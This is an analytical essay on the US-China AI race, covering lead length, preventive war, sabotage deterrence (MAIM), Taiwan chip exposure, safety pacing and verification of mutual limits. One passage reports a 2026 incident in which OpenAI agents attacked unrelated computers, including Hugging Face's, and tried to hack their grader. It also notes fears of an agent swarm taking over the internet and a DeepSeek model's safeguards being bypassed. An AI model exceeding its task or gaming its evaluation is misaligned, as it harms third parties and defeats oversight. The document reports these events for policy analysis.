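Some of the most feared uses of AI require much more than a model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes worries that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or run a missile defense that stops every missile. Either would undermine the enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But finding submarines would require sensors across an ocean, and missile defense would require interceptors. If the United States took five years to build the interceptors and China matched its model in seven months, China would have more than four years to design countermeasures with an equal model before the defense was ready. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

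A short lead would matter more if technology advanced much faster. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's rate. Manufacturing and testing would still slow the leader down, but a rival might not want to rely on that delay.

A short lead is more likely to matter on its own in cyber operations. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that hacking has no equivalent of mutual assured destruction. A country with a weaker model might be unable to stop a cyberattack on its banks or retaliate with one of its own. This may exaggerate the danger, since the victim could respond with sanctions or conventional force. The fear of such an attack still helps explain why each side closely watches the other's hacking models.

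### Why closing windows are dangerous

Political scientists studied temporary military advantages long before AI. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Jack Levy, 1987) explains why a state that expects to become weaker relative to a rival may prefer to fight now, while its chances are better, if it thinks a war or a humiliating retreat is likely later. Levy distinguished this preventive motive, which can exist without any immediate threat, from preemption, in which a state strikes because it believes an attack is imminent.

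In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera used "window of opportunity" for a fading chance to attack and "window of vulnerability" for a growing exposure to attack. Both put pressure on a state to act early. They also make agreements less attractive, because a declining state has to worry that its rival will grow stronger and then break the deal. Leaders act on what they believe, so even an imagined window can lead to war.

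Japan's situation in 1941 resembles the dispute over chips. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and was building a far larger navy. Japanese leaders expected to grow weaker every month, so they attacked in December. But the fear of losing ground often doesn't lead to war. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some Americans urged using them against the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Truman didn't do so.

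Both governments could believe that time is against them in AI. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Some Chinese developers think the gap is widening. These beliefs contradict each other, but each gives the side that holds it a reason to hurry.

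The United States keeps producing new models, so it rarely has to act on a lead immediately or lose the chance for good. This should calm both sides somewhat. The pressure to act is greater if leaders think the next model will be decisive or that the whole American lead is about to end.

A follower can respond to that fear by stealing, sabotaging or striking. Theft is the least dangerous, because it can restore the balance without damaging anything. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described American models as a threat and named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. The head of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 said such a weapon "can't remain solely in American hands".

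Uncertainty adds to the risk. Countries can count each other's missiles by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues explain that AI capability is hard to measure, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A country might also not know that its networks had been compromised. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to use force. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they warn Washington against provoking it into doing so.

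### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the fear of sabotage to promote stability. The idea is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centers. A state that expects this has less reason to make the bid.

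Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI projects are already under threat of sabotage because they are fairly easy to sabotage. They want to make this threat less dangerous by clarifying how states would escalate and by keeping data centers away from cities. Their best argument is that a major power is unlikely to let a rival gain permanent dominance without trying to stop it.

One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, while MAIM requires a state to act beforehand, based on a guess about someone else's research. Large data centers are visible from space, but satellite images don't show whether one is being used to train a dangerous model or to serve customers. If progress is gradual, it may also be unclear when ordinary competition becomes a bid for dominance.

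Sabotage might not achieve much, either. The United States has about 14 million H100e, and destroying Colossus 2, its largest AI data center, would remove only about 8% of them. If the attack interrupted a training run, the developer could resume it elsewhere from a saved copy. To eliminate a seven-month lead, sabotage would have to delay every leading American developer by seven months.

A campaign that large would be very hard to keep covert. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centers could start a nuclear war, so the threat to do it may not be believable. Covert cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but the victim can repair the damage. If the leader's newest models make its networks harder to penetrate, a follower relying on MAIM also has a reason to sabotage early, before it loses the ability.

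### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and TSMC alone earns 70% of global contract chipmaking revenue. Industries that use chips as direct inputs produce almost $6 trillion a year. A war or blockade would hurt nearly all of them, including American AI companies that depend on TSMC for new processors.

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It used input-output tables, which show what industries buy from one another, to trace chips through each economy. The estimate covers semiconductors in general. This exposure gives Beijing a good reason to avoid a war.

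Counting only AI chips, the United States might lose more new production than China in a war over Taiwan, because Nvidia relies on TSMC while Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war would disrupt Chinese chipmaking less than Taiwan's, because an enemy would probably have to bomb the Chinese factories to stop them. But war would still hurt Chinese production, because the factories use foreign machines and Huawei still needs smuggled memory.

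Seizing or destroying TSMC's factories would be a poor way for China to catch up quickly in AI, because existing chips would preserve the American lead for years. China has about 12 million fewer H100e than the United States. At its 2026 rate of production, it would need about 11 years to close that gap, even if the United States added nothing. Faster Chinese production would shorten that time, but not to a few months.

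Chip controls still affect the decision in a worrying way, because China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's factories if it can't freely buy the best AI chips they make. China's much wider dependence on ordinary chips probably outweighs this for now. That could change as Chinese factories replace more foreign chips, especially if Beijing also came to believe that a coming American model would leave it permanently behind.

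### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Anthropic argues that a secure lead makes AI safer, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects talks with China to go better if the United States is well ahead. Noahpinion agrees that Beijing is more likely to cooperate on safety if it is in a weaker position.

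Anthropic also worries about Chinese safety practices. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluations. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Zhipu was more careful with GLM-5.3, for which it planned about two weeks of security checks before the public release and limits on who could use the most sensitive hacking functions, with access only for verified users. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

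In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast to control. Second, that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

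By slowing down alone, the United States can gain at most as much time as its lead over China. If American progress drops to half speed while China, seven months behind, continues at full speed, China catches up after 14 months. In that time, American developers make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven extra months for safety work. The maximum is the same at any other reduced speed. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require either Chinese cooperation or a lead of 12 to 24 months, the range that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

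This assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's, but Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation, which 80,000 Hours describes as equivalent to having four times as many chips. If the best American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the lead would last longer than 14 months.

Qian doubts that the United States would ever feel its lead was large enough to slow down. People in Washington told Qian that stricter chip controls would make the country comfortable with slowing down, but nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which doesn't set a threshold either.

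In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries should not sacrifice regulation to win the AI race, because a technological lead disappears in months while the risks created by weaker rules can last. Abiri cites the gap between American and Chinese AI models' test scores, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure of the lag, but a lag of seven months supports much the same argument. A military that skips three months of tests on a weapon gains at most three more months of advantage, and it may keep a hidden fault for as long as the weapon is in service.

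Both sides think that fear of a close rival weakens testing. Anthropic would reduce that fear by widening the lead, and Abiri by rejecting the logic of the race. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview while it was ahead gives its view some support. But the Pentagon decided in January that moving too slowly was worse than "imperfect alignment", even though the United States was ahead. A lead gives a country time for testing, but the country can easily use that time to extend the lead instead.

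### Proposals for mutual limits

Under Amodei's plan, AI companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, and democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The measures with China range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government in July to prepare for international pacing. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

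Neither government welcomed Amodei's call for a joint slowdown. Trump said that the United States couldn't afford to lose its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's leaders dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*), and the Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance. The complaint is understandable because Amodei also supports restricting distillation and China's access to chips, which could make a joint slowdown look to Beijing like a plan for the United States to widen its lead and win.

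The New Indian Express describes a model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, in one case, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more worried about a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. Sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than another export rule. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust.

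Verification is the hardest part of an AI agreement because nobody has a reliable way to measure from outside how fast AI is improving itself. Amodei compares a limit on that speed to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but inspectors can count missiles. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. By that logic, an AI agreement should start with things outsiders can see, such as large data centers and chips. But China would have reason to refuse a freeze on both countries' compute at current levels, because it would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one.
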